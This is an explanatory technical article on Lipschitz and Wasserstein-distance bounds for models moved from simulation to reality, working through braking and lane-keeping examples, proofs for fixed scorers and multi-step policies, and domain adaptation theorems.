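# Lipschitz bounds on learned models moved from simulation to reality

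## What is compared, and the terms the bounds use

Sim-to-real transfer means training or testing a learned model in simulation and then using it in the physical world. It is common in robotics and automated driving, where real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that road tests alone would have to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. But a simulator only approximates roads, tyres, sensors and traffic, so the model receives different inputs in the physical world. Engineers miss failures when the simulator is milder than reality, and spend time on faults the real system does not have when it is harsher.

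A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's score can change when the model is moved from simulation to reality. It combines the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input and the distance between the simulated and real inputs. Both the rate and the distance depend on how they are defined.

### One braking test and three questions

In an invented example, a simulated car brakes from a fixed speed and stops after 10 or 12 metres, while the real car, under the same command, stops after 11 or 14 metres. For each car, the two distances are equally likely. A scorer, a learned function that gives a number to an input, rates each stop. It gives 1 to any stop within 10 metres, takes off 0.1 for each further metre, and gives 0 from 20 metres on. Actual models of braking can also differ by several metres. In *OSC2Runner* (2026), a study of driving simulation, a car in a detailed physics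 engine took 28.3 metres to stop on a dry road, whereas the textbook formula for constant deceleration gives 20.6.

The scorer's average output falls from 0.9 in the simulator (the mean of 1.0 and 0.8) to 0.75 in reality (the mean of 0.9 and 0.6), a change of 0.15. How far this average can move depends on the scorer and the two distributions of stopping distance, not on whether the ratings are correct.

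A smooth scorer can still be inaccurate. If there is a wall 13 metres ahead of the real car, the 14-metre stop is a crash, but the scorer still gives it 0.6. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "objective gap" for cases where success in simulation is not success in reality. In its example, a robot inserts a part to the right depth, and the simulator counts this as a success although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A smoother scorer would not help here. *Physical AI* recommends checking the success rule against physical outcomes to detect the gap, then redefining success and reward and relabelling the data to fix it. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly define robustness as stability under perturbation and add that it does not by itself establish correspondence with reality.

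Over a whole run, an error in one step changes the situation in which the next decision is made. A car that brakes in traffic, for example, changes its speed and its distance from the car ahead before it brakes again. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the "reality gap", a difference between two environments, from the "performance gap", the absolute difference between one policy's expected total score in the simulator and in the real environment. The bounds for policies limit the performance gap, also called the "sim-to-real gap". This gap can be small even when the simulator is poor, since a policy may be insensitive to the things the simulator gets wrong.

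### Metric, Lipschitz constant, coupling and W1

A metric d assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is never negative, is zero only between a point and itself, and is the same in both directions, and a detour through another point never makes it shorter. For two stopping distances x and y, the natural choice is their absolute difference in metres, d(x, y) = |x − y|.

The Lipschitz constant L of a scorer f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

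L = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / d(x, y), over all pairs of different inputs x and y.

For the braking scorer, L is 0.1 per metre. The constant is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, so one steep stretch determines it. A scorer that is flat except for a drop from 1 to 0 between 12.9 and 13.0 metres has a constant of 10 per metre, and one that jumps at exactly 13 metres has no finite constant. The basic bounds use a single constant for the whole range of inputs, but *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) also describes a local version, in which each neighbourhood of inputs has its own constant.

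A coupling is a way of pairing draws from two distributions that leaves each distribution unchanged. The two distributions of stops allow many couplings, among them these:

| Pairing of simulated with real stops | Distances in metres | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with 11, and 12 with 14 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Independent draws (four equally likely pairs) | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 with 14, and 12 with 11 | 4, 1 | 2.5 |

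Under each of them, the simulated stop is still 10 or 12 metres half the time each, and the real one 11 or 14. The first row gives the smallest possible average distance. To show this, let t be the probability of the pair (10, 11). Because both distributions must stay the same, t determines the other three probabilities, and the average distance is 2.5 − 2t. Since t cannot exceed one half, the minimum is 1.5 metres.

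This minimum is the Wasserstein distance W1, or earth mover's distance:

W1(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)], over all couplings (X, Y) of P and Q.

Here E denotes an average. W1 is popularly called the earth mover's distance because, if the two distributions are pictured as heaps of soil, it is the least average distance the soil in one heap must travel to form the other.

When the quantity is a single number, the best coupling matches smallest with smallest and largest with largest. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) compares simulated and recorded repair times this way, sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between entries of equal rank. The result equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Engineers call this area the area validation metric, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect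 Models* (2020) credits to Roy and Oberkampf. For the car, the curves are 0.5 apart between 10 and 11 metres and again between 12 and 14 metres, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 metres. Images and robot states have no such ordering, and estimating W1 from samples of them is a separate problem.

There is a second route to the same number. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that W1 equals the largest difference in average that any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can show between the two distributions:

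W1(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

If f in the example is the stopping distance itself, its average is 11 metres in the simulator and 12.5 in reality, a difference of 1.5. Any coupling gives an upper limit on W1, and any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 gives a lower limit. For the car the two limits are equal, so W1 is 1.5 metres. If the functions may have a constant up to K, the largest difference becomes K times W1, as Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) point out in *Wasserstein GAN*, their paper on image generation. The bound for a fixed scorer depends on this scaling.

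### Total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Two other measures of the difference between distributions appear often in learning theory. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the car, the event "the stop is exactly 10 or 12 metres" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 in reality, so total variation is 1, its highest possible value. Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(P‖Q), is the average under P of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is infinite whenever P gives some probability to an outcome that has probability 0 under Q. For the car, KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) are both infinite.

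If engineers now improve the simulator until the real stops are only a millimetre longer than the simulated ones, W1 falls to 0.001 metres. Total variation stays at 1 and the divergence stays infinite until the match is perfect.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a learned model of an environment. The real step adds or subtracts a number c1 with equal probability, and the modelled step does the same with c2. From a single starting state, with c1 and c2 positive and different, total variation is 1, the divergence is infinite, and W1 is |c1 − c2|, which is 0.1 when c1 = 1 and c2 = 1.1. Their own example starts from a uniform distribution over states, where total variation is 1 only if the two sets of outcomes do not overlap, a condition they state.

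Arjovsky and colleagues give a reason to think that such examples are not limited to distributions with two outcomes. They compare two parallel line segments in a plane, a distance θ apart, with probability spread evenly along each. W1 is θ, and total variation is 1 for every θ above zero. They argue that images and other high-dimensional data tend to lie on thin surfaces within a much larger space, and that two such surfaces are unlikely to share more than a negligible part. This may well be true of the surfaces that simulated and real camera images lie on.

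Noise weakens the contrast between W1 and the other two measures. If stopping distances follow two normal curves of equal spread, W1 is the distance between their means, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works out, but total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence also shrink smoothly as the curves approach each other. Total variation has the advantage of limiting the change in average score for any scorer with a bounded range, including one that jumps at 13 metres. A small W1 guarantees a small change only if the scorer's rate of change is limited.

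### Terms for a run of many steps

A policy is a rule, today usually a neural network, that chooses an action from a state or an observation. For the car, the state might be its speed and its distance from the obstacle, and the action the pressure on the brake. A policy may choose at random, so it is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A real robot has sensor readings instead of the state itself, and these can differ from the simulated ones. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences between simulator and reality into those of observation, action, transition and reward. The simplest bounds cover only differences in transition, and assume that the policy has access to the state and that the reward function is the same in simulation and reality.

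The transition kernel, written p(s′|s, a), is the distribution of the next state given the present state and action. The simulator has one kernel and reality another. The one-step simulator error Δ is the largest W1 distance between the two over all states and actions. In the car example, the action is "brake fully at this speed" and the stopping distance describes the next state. The simulated and real distributions are 1.5 metres apart for that state and action, so Δ is at least 1.5 metres. Any pairing of simulated and real next states from the same state and action gives an upper limit on the distance at that point. *IDEA* (2026), on transferring controllers for groups of agents, uses this fact in its proof. An upper limit on Δ must hold for every state and action, including states that nobody has tried.

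Discounting gives later rewards less weight. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total discounted reward of an endless run stays finite as long as single rewards are bounded. The maximum total grows quickly as γ approaches 1, since the weights add up to 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A total weight of 100 equals that of 100 undiscounted steps, or five seconds for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

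The value function V(s) is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, or costs, from state s under a given policy. Suppose the car earns 1 for every step before a crash and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A state from which it never crashes has value 10, while a state from which it earns three rewards and then crashes has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because V gives each state a number, it too can have a Lipschitz constant. Unlike a fixed scorer, V depends on the transition kernel, so the same policy has one value function in the simulator and another in reality. The average of V over the starting states is the policy's whole-run score. Once trained, a network that estimates V is a scorer.

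The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, a method for the safe transfer of robot policies, define it as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(state s at step t), with the sum running from t = 0.

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the next 0.09, and the first ten together about 0.65. The measure matters because a simulator error does no harm in states the policy never reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) bounds the change in a policy's value by an average of one-step errors over this measure, whereas a cruder argument would use the largest error Δ.

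### Dependence on metric and units

W1 has the units of the metric used to compute it. *The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study* (2023), which compares simulations of carbon dioxide flow with a laboratory experiment, reports the distances in grams times centimetres. For the car, switching from metres to centimetres changes W1 from 1.5 to 150 and the scorer's constant from 0.1 to 0.001. Their product stays the same, provided that both use the same metric.

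Distance is harder to define when a state mixes quantities such as position and speed. Adding a difference in metres to a difference in metres per second requires choosing how much speed counts as one metre. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022), on tests for automated vehicles, multiplies each parameter by a chosen weight before it computes a Wasserstein distance. A larger weight on speed can raise W1 and lower the Lipschitz constant, and their product can change.

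In the extreme case, the metric puts every two different points at distance 1, and W1 becomes total variation, as *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) notes, citing the mathematician Cédric Villani. For the car, total variation is 1, and the scorer's constant is also 1, the full range of its ratings. Le Lan and colleagues show that every bounded function is Lipschitz under this metric, while only constant functions are Lipschitz under a metric that puts all states at distance zero. A Lipschitz constant published without its metric therefore cannot be used in a bound, and two constants are comparable only if they refer to the same distances.

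## Proofs for a fixed scorer given real inputs

Suppose engineers have finished training a scorer f and will not change it. Suppose also that its real inputs come from ordinary use, and not from an optimizer that searches for high scores. The change in its average output between simulation and reality then obeys

|E_real[f] − E_sim[f]| ≤ L · W1(P_sim, P_real),

where L is the scorer's Lipschitz constant and both L and W1 use the same metric d.

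### Proof from a coupling

Take any coupling of the two input distributions, with X the simulated input and Y the real one. Then

|E_sim[f] − E_real[f]| = |E[f(X) − f(Y)]|
≤ E|f(X) − f(Y)|
≤ L · E[d(X, Y)].

The first line holds because a coupling leaves each distribution unchanged, the second because the size of an average is at most the average size, and the third by the definition of L. The left side is the same for every coupling, so the inequality holds for the coupling with the smallest average distance, which is W1. The argument works in any number of dimensions, does not depend on how the scorer was trained, and requires only that the averages are finite.

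In the braking test, W1 is 1.5 metres. A stricter scorer gives 1 to any stop within 10 metres, takes off 0.2 for each further metre, and gives 0 from 15 metres on. Its average score can therefore change by at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The average falls from 0.8 in the simulator (the mean of 1.0 and 0.6) to 0.5 in reality (the mean of 0.8 and 0.2). This change equals the bound because the scorer is linear over the range containing all four stops.

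### Why no smaller number works

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the difference in a scorer's average can be as large as L · W1 when all we know is that its Lipschitz constant is L, so no smaller bound holds for every such scorer. Proving a sharper bound requires more information about the scorer.

The proof also shows when a given scorer reaches the bound. The second and third lines must both be equalities for the best coupling, so the scorer must change at its full rate L between the two inputs in every pair, and in the same direction for all pairs. For the car, it must drop by 0.2 between 10 and 11 metres and by 0.4 between 12 and 14. Its values between 11 and 12 metres do not matter. A scorer that gives a 12-metre stop 1 and subtracts 0.2 for each metre above or below 12 has the same Lipschitz constant, but its average falls only from 0.8 to 0.7 because its changes partly cancel.

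Knowing the range of the scores can sharpen the bound. Suppose the simulated car always stops after 10 metres, and the real car does too, except in one run in a hundred, when a brake fault stretches the stop to 110 metres. W1 is then 1 metre, and the bound L · W1 is 0.2. But 99% of the runs are identical, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score can change by at most 0.01, which is also the total variation here. The proof gives the same 0.01 if it uses the smaller of L · d(X, Y) and 1 for each pair. This bound is never worse than L · W1 or total variation.

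### Single outputs and retrained scorers

The inequality limits the difference between average scores, not the difference between the scores of one simulated output and one real output. The simulator's 10-metre stop scores 1.0 and the real car's 14-metre stop scores 0.2, a difference of 0.8, even though the bound is 0.3. Two separate runs could score very differently even if the two distributions were identical.

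To bound the difference between two individual scores, engineers need paired inputs. If the same command on the same road gives x in the simulator and y in reality, then |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L · d(x, y). The coupling in the proof does not provide such pairs, because it matches 12 metres with 14 metres whether or not the same road conditions produced both.

The inequality also does not compare two scorers, one trained on simulated data and one on real data. A small change in the data can lead some training procedures to a very different function, so a bound on this difference also needs the procedure to be stable. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem of this kind by Cortes and Mohri. It covers procedures that minimize the average loss plus β‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ measures the size of a function built from a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) and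 β sets the strength of the penalty. If f_sim and f_real are the two trained functions, then for every input x and label y

|loss(f_real(x), y) − loss(f_sim(x), y)| ≤ μR √((disc + μη)/β).

μ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction, R² is an upper bound on the kernel's value for an input paired with itself, and η is the largest loss between the simulated and real label rules on the simulated sample. The discrepancy, disc, is the most that the average loss between two functions in the class can differ from one sample to the other. The theorem assumes that the real label rule belongs to that class.

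With μ = R = 1, η = 0 and β = 0.1, a discrepancy of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.32. Cutting the discrepancy to a quarter only halves the bound, because of the square root. A larger β brings the two scorers closer together, but each fits its own data less well. The survey lists support vector machines and kernel ridge regression among the procedures covered. The theorem does not cover deep networks trained by gradient descent, so it gives no guarantee for most of the scorers that engineers would now retrain.

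### Pass/fail thresholds

Engineers often want the share of runs that pass or fail rather than an average score. The indicator of failure is 1 when f reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. If the score varies continuously, the indicator jumps at t and has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the inequality does not apply directly.

A ramp solves the problem. Let r be 0 up to t − h, rise in a straight line to 1 at t, and stay at 1 from there on. Its slope is 1/h, so r(f) has a constant of at most L/h. The ramp is never below the indicator of f ≥ t and never above the indicator of f ≥ t − h. Therefore

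P_real(f ≥ t) ≤ E_real[r(f)] ≤ E_sim[r(f)] + (L/h)·W1 ≤ P_sim(f ≥ t − h) + (L/h)·W1.

The same argument with the two worlds exchanged gives a lower limit, which is the useful one when a high score means success:

P_real(f ≥ t) ≥ P_sim(f ≥ t + h) − (L/h)·W1.

Suppose f rates the danger of a stop from 0 to 1, with a slope of 0.2 per metre, and a rating of 0.8 or more counts as failure. Engineers have improved the simulator until W1 is 5 centimetres, so L · W1 is 0.01. The simulated shares in the second column are invented.

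| Ramp width h | Simulated runs with f ≥ 0.8 − h | (L/h)·W1 | Limit on real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 20% | 21.5% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 2.5% | 14.5% |

Every row gives a valid limit, so engineers may use the smallest, 8%. A narrow ramp makes the distance term large, while a wide ramp counts many harmless runs as near failures. The average danger score, by comparison, can change by at most 0.01.

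The 5% failure rate in the third row can actually occur. Suppose every simulated stop scores just under 0.6, and one real stop in twenty is about a metre longer and scores 0.8. The two distributions are then about 5 centimetres apart, and the real failure rate is 5%.

The method is weak for rare failures. The ramp must be narrower than 0.8, so the distance term always exceeds 0.01/0.8, or 1.25%, even if the simulator never produces a dangerous stop. A limit of one failure in a million would require W1 below 4 micrometres.

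### From average output to accuracy

To bound a scorer's accuracy, let y(x) be the true label of input x, and suppose the same label rule holds in both worlds and has Lipschitz constant L_y. By the triangle inequality, the error |f(x) − y(x)| changes at a rate of at most L_f + L_y, where L_f is the scorer's constant. Applying the basic inequality to the error instead of the output gives

|E_real|f − y| − E_sim|f − y|| ≤ (L_f + L_y)·W1.

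Suppose the correct rating of a stop falls by 0.1 for each metre beyond 10 metres, while the scorer's rating falls by 0.2. The mean error is 0.1 in the simulator and 0.25 in reality, an increase of 0.15, against a bound of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The bound is loose because the two ratings fall together, so their difference changes by only 0.1 per metre. The increase could come close to 0.45 only if the scorer's rating rose where the correct rating fell.

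If the label rule itself differs between the worlds, a further term appears:

E_real|f − y_real| ≤ E_sim|f − y_sim| + (L_f + L_y)·W1 + E_real|y_sim − y_real|,

where L_y now belongs to the simulator's label rule. With the wall 13 metres ahead of the real car, the correct rating of the 14-metre stop is 0 instead of 0.6. Half the real stops are of this kind, so the last term is 0.3. Recordings of stopping distances would be the same with and without the wall, so no amount of unlabelled real data could reveal this term.

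*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives a more general form, in which the gap in error is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the Wasserstein distance between the two domains. If each data point consists of an input and its label, the distance includes any change in the label rule, but engineers then need real labels to measure it.

### Wasserstein bounds in domain adaptation

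Domain adaptation is the study of how to train a model with labels from one setting, the source, so that it performs well in another, the target, often without target labels. Simulation and reality are one such pair. Wasserstein theorems in this field add a term for the label rule to the inequality above, but in a different form.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, consider a class of classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constants of at most L. They prove that

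E_real|f − y| ≤ E_sim|f − y| + 2L·W1 + λ.

Here λ is the smallest sum of simulated and real error that any single classifier in the class can reach, and f* is a classifier that reaches it. The proof first compares f with f*. Each has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so the average difference between them changes by at most 2L · W1 from simulation to reality. Replacing f* with the true labels then adds its simulated and real errors to the bound, and these sum to λ.

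The theorem assumes the same label rule in simulation and reality. The term λ is still needed because the rule may be too steep to belong to the class. If the rule does belong, λ is zero and the theorem becomes the accuracy bound above with L_f = L_y = L.

In an earlier theorem, Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, obtained the same structure without a visible Lipschitz constant:

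real error ≤ simulated error + W1 + λ.

This proof uses a kernel distance and limits the norm of the loss function to 1. Such a function changes between two inputs by at most their kernel distance, so it has Lipschitz constant 1 under that metric. As in the proof above, the next steps are to bound the difference for an arbitrary coupling and then choose the coupling that gives the smallest bound. Another version uses the W1 distance between samples and adds terms that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes.

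Redko and colleagues argue that such bounds are tighter than those based on total variation, because W1 is at most the diameter of the input space times total variation. For scores between 0 and 1, this inequality guarantees a bound at least as tight only if the Lipschitz constant L times the diameter is at most 1. In the example with the 110-metre stop, the total variation bound was tighter, at 0.01 compared with 0.2 for L · W1.

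When a scorer matches every label in its labelled set, the distance term can be smaller. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) replaces W1 with the average distance from a real input to the nearest labelled one, provided that the scorer and the label rule are both Lipschitz. With labelled stops at 10 and 12 metres and real stops at 12 and 14, this average is 1 metre, while W1 is 2. The average is smaller because several real inputs can have the same nearest neighbour, whereas a coupling can use each labelled stop only for its own share of the probability.

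None of these theorems directly bounds the share of wrong decisions. If labels are 0 or 1 and the decision threshold is one half, each wrong decision has an error of at least one half, so the share of wrong decisions is at most twice the mean error. With such labels, the label rule can be Lipschitz only if a gap separates the two classes. Shen and colleagues describe the mean error as the probability that the classifier and the label rule disagree, which is exact only when both give 0 or 1. But a function that takes only those two values and has a finite Lipschitz constant cannot change within a connected region.

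Shen and colleagues also trained networks to reduce the W1 distance between the distributions of their internal features on source and target data. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 82.4% on twelve transfers between types of product review, and from 85.4% to 92.7% on twelve transfers between image collections. Matching covariances instead reached 82.2% on the reviews, and matching kernel averages reached 92.0% on the images. These results suggest that reducing the distance helps, but they do not test the theorem. Shen and colleagues did not report the constant L, and argued only that regularized weights keep it from becoming too large.

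### Adaptation without real labels

Matching features can also increase λ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example on a line. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain, although W1 is 2. Adding 1 to each source input and subtracting 1 from each target input spreads both distributions evenly from 0 to 1 and reduces W1 to zero, but the source and target labels are then opposite at almost every point. For any classifier that uses these features and outputs only 0 or 1, the source and target error rates add up to 1.

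Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that replaces λ with an explicit label term, the average difference between the two label rules, taken over whichever input distribution makes it smaller. In their example, the feature map raises this term from 1/2 to 1. Their bound measures the distance between the input distributions with a quantity related to total variation, but the label term has the same role as in the accuracy bound above. *DIRL* (2020), on transfer from simulation to real robots, also warns that matching input distributions alone fails when the labels, or the inputs belonging to each label, shift between the two.

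Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the sum of a classifier's error rates in simulation and reality when the class proportions differ between the two. If half the simulated runs succeed but only a tenth of the real ones do, and the features match perfectly, their formula gives a sum of at least about 0.07. A direct count gives a higher limit of 0.4, the difference between the two success rates, because a classifier with matched features predicts success equally often in both domains.

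The experiments used three collections of digit images that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target data rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source data kept improving.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) gives more general limits for any learner that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It examines three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some classifier in the class does well in both domains, and the label rule is the same in both. If either of the first two is missing, the other two do not guarantee success, so similar inputs and a shared label rule are not enough.

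This is consistent with the accuracy bound, which requires a limit on how fast labels change as well as a small W1 and a shared label rule. Suppose all simulated stops are an even number of millimetres long, all real stops are one millimetre longer, and the label is 1 for even lengths and 0 for odd ones. A scorer that always gives 1 is perfect in the simulator and always wrong in reality, although W1 is one millimetre and the rule is the same. The label's constant is 1 per millimetre, so the bound allows a change of 1, which is what happens. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that real labels vary slowly, so this remains an assumption about the task.

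Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also examine the common practice of giving simulated examples more weight where real inputs are frequent. They show that two tasks can look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly harms it in the other.

Unlabelled real data can still help under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the input space grows, even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the labelled source sample does not need to be larger than in ordinary learning.

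### The worst case over a Wasserstein ball

The basic inequality can also be written as a statement about every possible reality within a given distance of the simulator. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains all distributions Q with W1(P_sim, Q) ≤ ε. For each of them, E_Q[f] differs from the simulated average by at most Lε, so

sup E_Q[f] ≤ E_sim[f] + Lε, over all Q in the ball,

and the smallest average in the ball is at least E_sim[f] − Lε. Distributionally robust optimization is the practice of choosing a model by its worst average over such a set of distributions. If f is the loss of a model, minimizing the simulated loss plus ε times its Lipschitz constant therefore minimizes an upper limit on the worst case.

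*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) applies this idea to domain adaptation. It estimates the distance between the two domains from samples, uses the estimate to set the radius, and derives a guarantee for the target domain. Its argument uses a one-to-one optimal transport map from source inputs to target inputs.

The worst case equals the bound if probability can move an average distance of ε along paths where f changes at its full rate L in the harmful direction. The stricter braking scorer meets this condition for radii up to 4 metres. Its score falls by 0.2 per metre until 15 metres, which leaves the simulated stops at 10 and 12 metres with 5 and 3 metres of room, or 4 on average. Within this range, the lowest possible average score is exactly 0.8 − 0.2ε. For larger radii the bound is negative, but the lowest average stays at 0.

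The average can rise less than it can fall. Stops shorter than 10 metres score no higher than a 10-metre stop, so the average can rise only if the 12-metre stops become shorter. It can rise by at most 0.2, to 1.0, although the bound for a radius of 1.5 metres allows a rise of 0.3.

When a score has no upper limit, the worst case can approach the bound through very rare and extreme events. Consider a cost that is zero up to 20 metres and then rises by 0.2 per metre without limit. Both simulated stops have zero cost. A radius of 1.5 metres allows 1% of the runs to move from 12 metres to 162 metres, which raises the average cost to 0.284. With ever rarer and longer stops, the average approaches 0.3 but never reaches it. A 162-metre stop from the test speed may be physically impossible, but the ball still contains such distributions because W1 limits only the average distance moved.

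## Proofs for a policy that acts over many steps

The inequality for a fixed scorer takes the real inputs as given. But over a whole run, a simulator error at one step shifts every later state. A proof therefore has to bound this drift and add up its effect on the rewards.

Suppose a policy steers a car along the centre of its lane, and the state is the car's offset from the centre in metres. The reward for each step falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at an offset of one metre and stays at 0 beyond that, so its Lipschitz constant K_R is 1 per metre. The simulator's next position is always within 1 centimetre of the real one, so the one-step simulator error Δ is 0.01 metres. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 20.

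### Drift after n steps

The closed-loop constant K is the largest factor by which one step under the policy can multiply the distance between two state distributions. If K is 0.9, the steering removes at least a tenth of any difference between two cars at each step, whereas if K is 1.1, the difference can grow by up to a tenth.

Let P_n and Q_n be the real and simulated state distributions after n steps, and let δ_n be the W1 distance between them. Both runs start from the same distribution, so δ_0 is zero. Asadi and colleagues compare P_n and Q_n by way of a third distribution, H_n, which results from n − 1 real steps followed by one simulated step. By the triangle inequality,

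δ_n ≤ W1(Q_n, H_n) + W1(H_n, P_n) ≤ K·δ_(n−1) + Δ.

Q_n and H_n both end with a simulated step, taken from distributions that are δ_(n−1) apart, and such a step multiplies the distance by at most K. H_n and P_n take their last step from the same real states, and from each of these states the simulated and real next states are at most Δ apart. It follows that δ_1 ≤ Δ and δ_2 ≤ Δ(1 + K), and by induction

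δ_n ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

The K in this argument is the simulator's. If H_n instead consists of n − 1 simulated steps followed by one real step, the same argument gives the bound with the real system's K, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two. Engineers can therefore study K entirely in the simulator, but they still need real data for Δ.

Asadi and colleagues prove their theorem for a fixed sequence of actions. It extends to a policy if we treat the policy and the transition kernel together as a single rule for the next state. The error of this combined rule is an average of the errors for single actions, so it is still at most Δ.

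Asadi and colleagues describe a random transition as a random choice among deterministic moves, and use the largest Lipschitz constant of any of these moves as K. In their example of a robot on a grid with obstacles, K is 2. If two robots in neighbouring cells both try to move up and an obstacle stops only one of them, the distance between them grows from one cell to two.

No smaller bound holds for all systems with the same K and Δ. If one world moves a state s to Ks and the other moves it to Ks + Δ, runs that start at 0 in each world are exactly Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)) apart after n steps.

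### The bound on total reward

At step n, the inequality for a fixed scorer limits the change in the average reward to K_R·δ_n. Asadi and colleagues add these changes over all steps, with weight γ^n for step n. If the reward depends only on the state, this gives

|V_real(s) − V_sim(s)| ≤ K_R·Δ Σ γ^n (1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), with the sum running from n = 1.

To work out the sum, collect the terms that contain the same power of K. The power K^i appears at every step after step i, with total weight γ^(i+1)/(1 − γ). The sum is therefore γ/(1 − γ) times 1 + γK + (γK)² + …, which is finite only if γK is below 1. In that case,

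|V_real(s) − V_sim(s)| ≤ γ·K_R·Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

K can therefore exceed 1, as long as discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the drift grows. For γ = 0.95, K must stay below 1/0.95, or about 1.053.

Asadi and colleagues use the two worlds above to show that the bound is tight for linear systems with linear rewards. The lane-keeping car can be such a system for part of its run. If an offset s becomes Ks in the simulator and Ks + 0.01 in reality, a car that starts at the centre stays there in the simulator and collects the full reward of 20, but drifts to one side in reality.

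| K | Real offset after 20 steps | Bound on the change in total reward | Reward actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 cm | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20 cm | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.04 | 30 cm | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 1.1 | 57 cm | none | 8.6 |

Both runs start in the same state and earn the same first reward, so at most 19 of the 20 points can change. The bound exceeds 19, and becomes vacuous, once K reaches about 1.042.

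For K above 1, the bound is far larger than the loss because it ignores the range of the rewards. Once the real car is a metre from the centre, its reward can fall no further, but the formula goes on subtracting. As with a fixed scorer, the remedy is to use the smaller of K_R·δ_n and 1 at each step. This sum is finite for every K, and in this example it equals the last column. When K is above 1, the sum depends on how many steps the drift takes to reach a metre, which is 42 for K = 1.04 and 26 for K = 1.1.

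### The Lipschitz constant of a value function

The value bound has a second reading. Start two cars in the same world at a distance d from each other. After n steps their state distributions are at most K^n·d apart, so their total rewards differ by at most K_R·d(1 + γK + (γK)² + …). The value function therefore has a Lipschitz constant L_V of at most

L_V ≤ K_R / (1 − γK),

and the value bound becomes γ·L_V·Δ/(1 − γ). Each step puts the car in a slightly wrong place, which costs at most L_V·Δ in later reward, and the discounted weights of all the steps add up to γ/(1 − γ). In the example, L_V is at most 6.9 per metre for K = 0.9, 20 for K = 1, and 83 for K = 1.04. If the starting states also differ between the two worlds, the bound needs a further term, L_V times the W1 distance between the two starting distributions.

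*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) shows that this limit on L_V cannot be improved in general. Its example is a system on the interval from −1 to 1, where each step multiplies the state by 1.15, stopping it at the ends of the interval, and the reward equals the state. For γ = 0.75, the product γK is 0.86 and the formula gives 7.27, which equals the slope of the value function at zero. For γ = 0.9, the product is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite, because two runs that start just either side of zero move to opposite ends of the interval, and the gap between them grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

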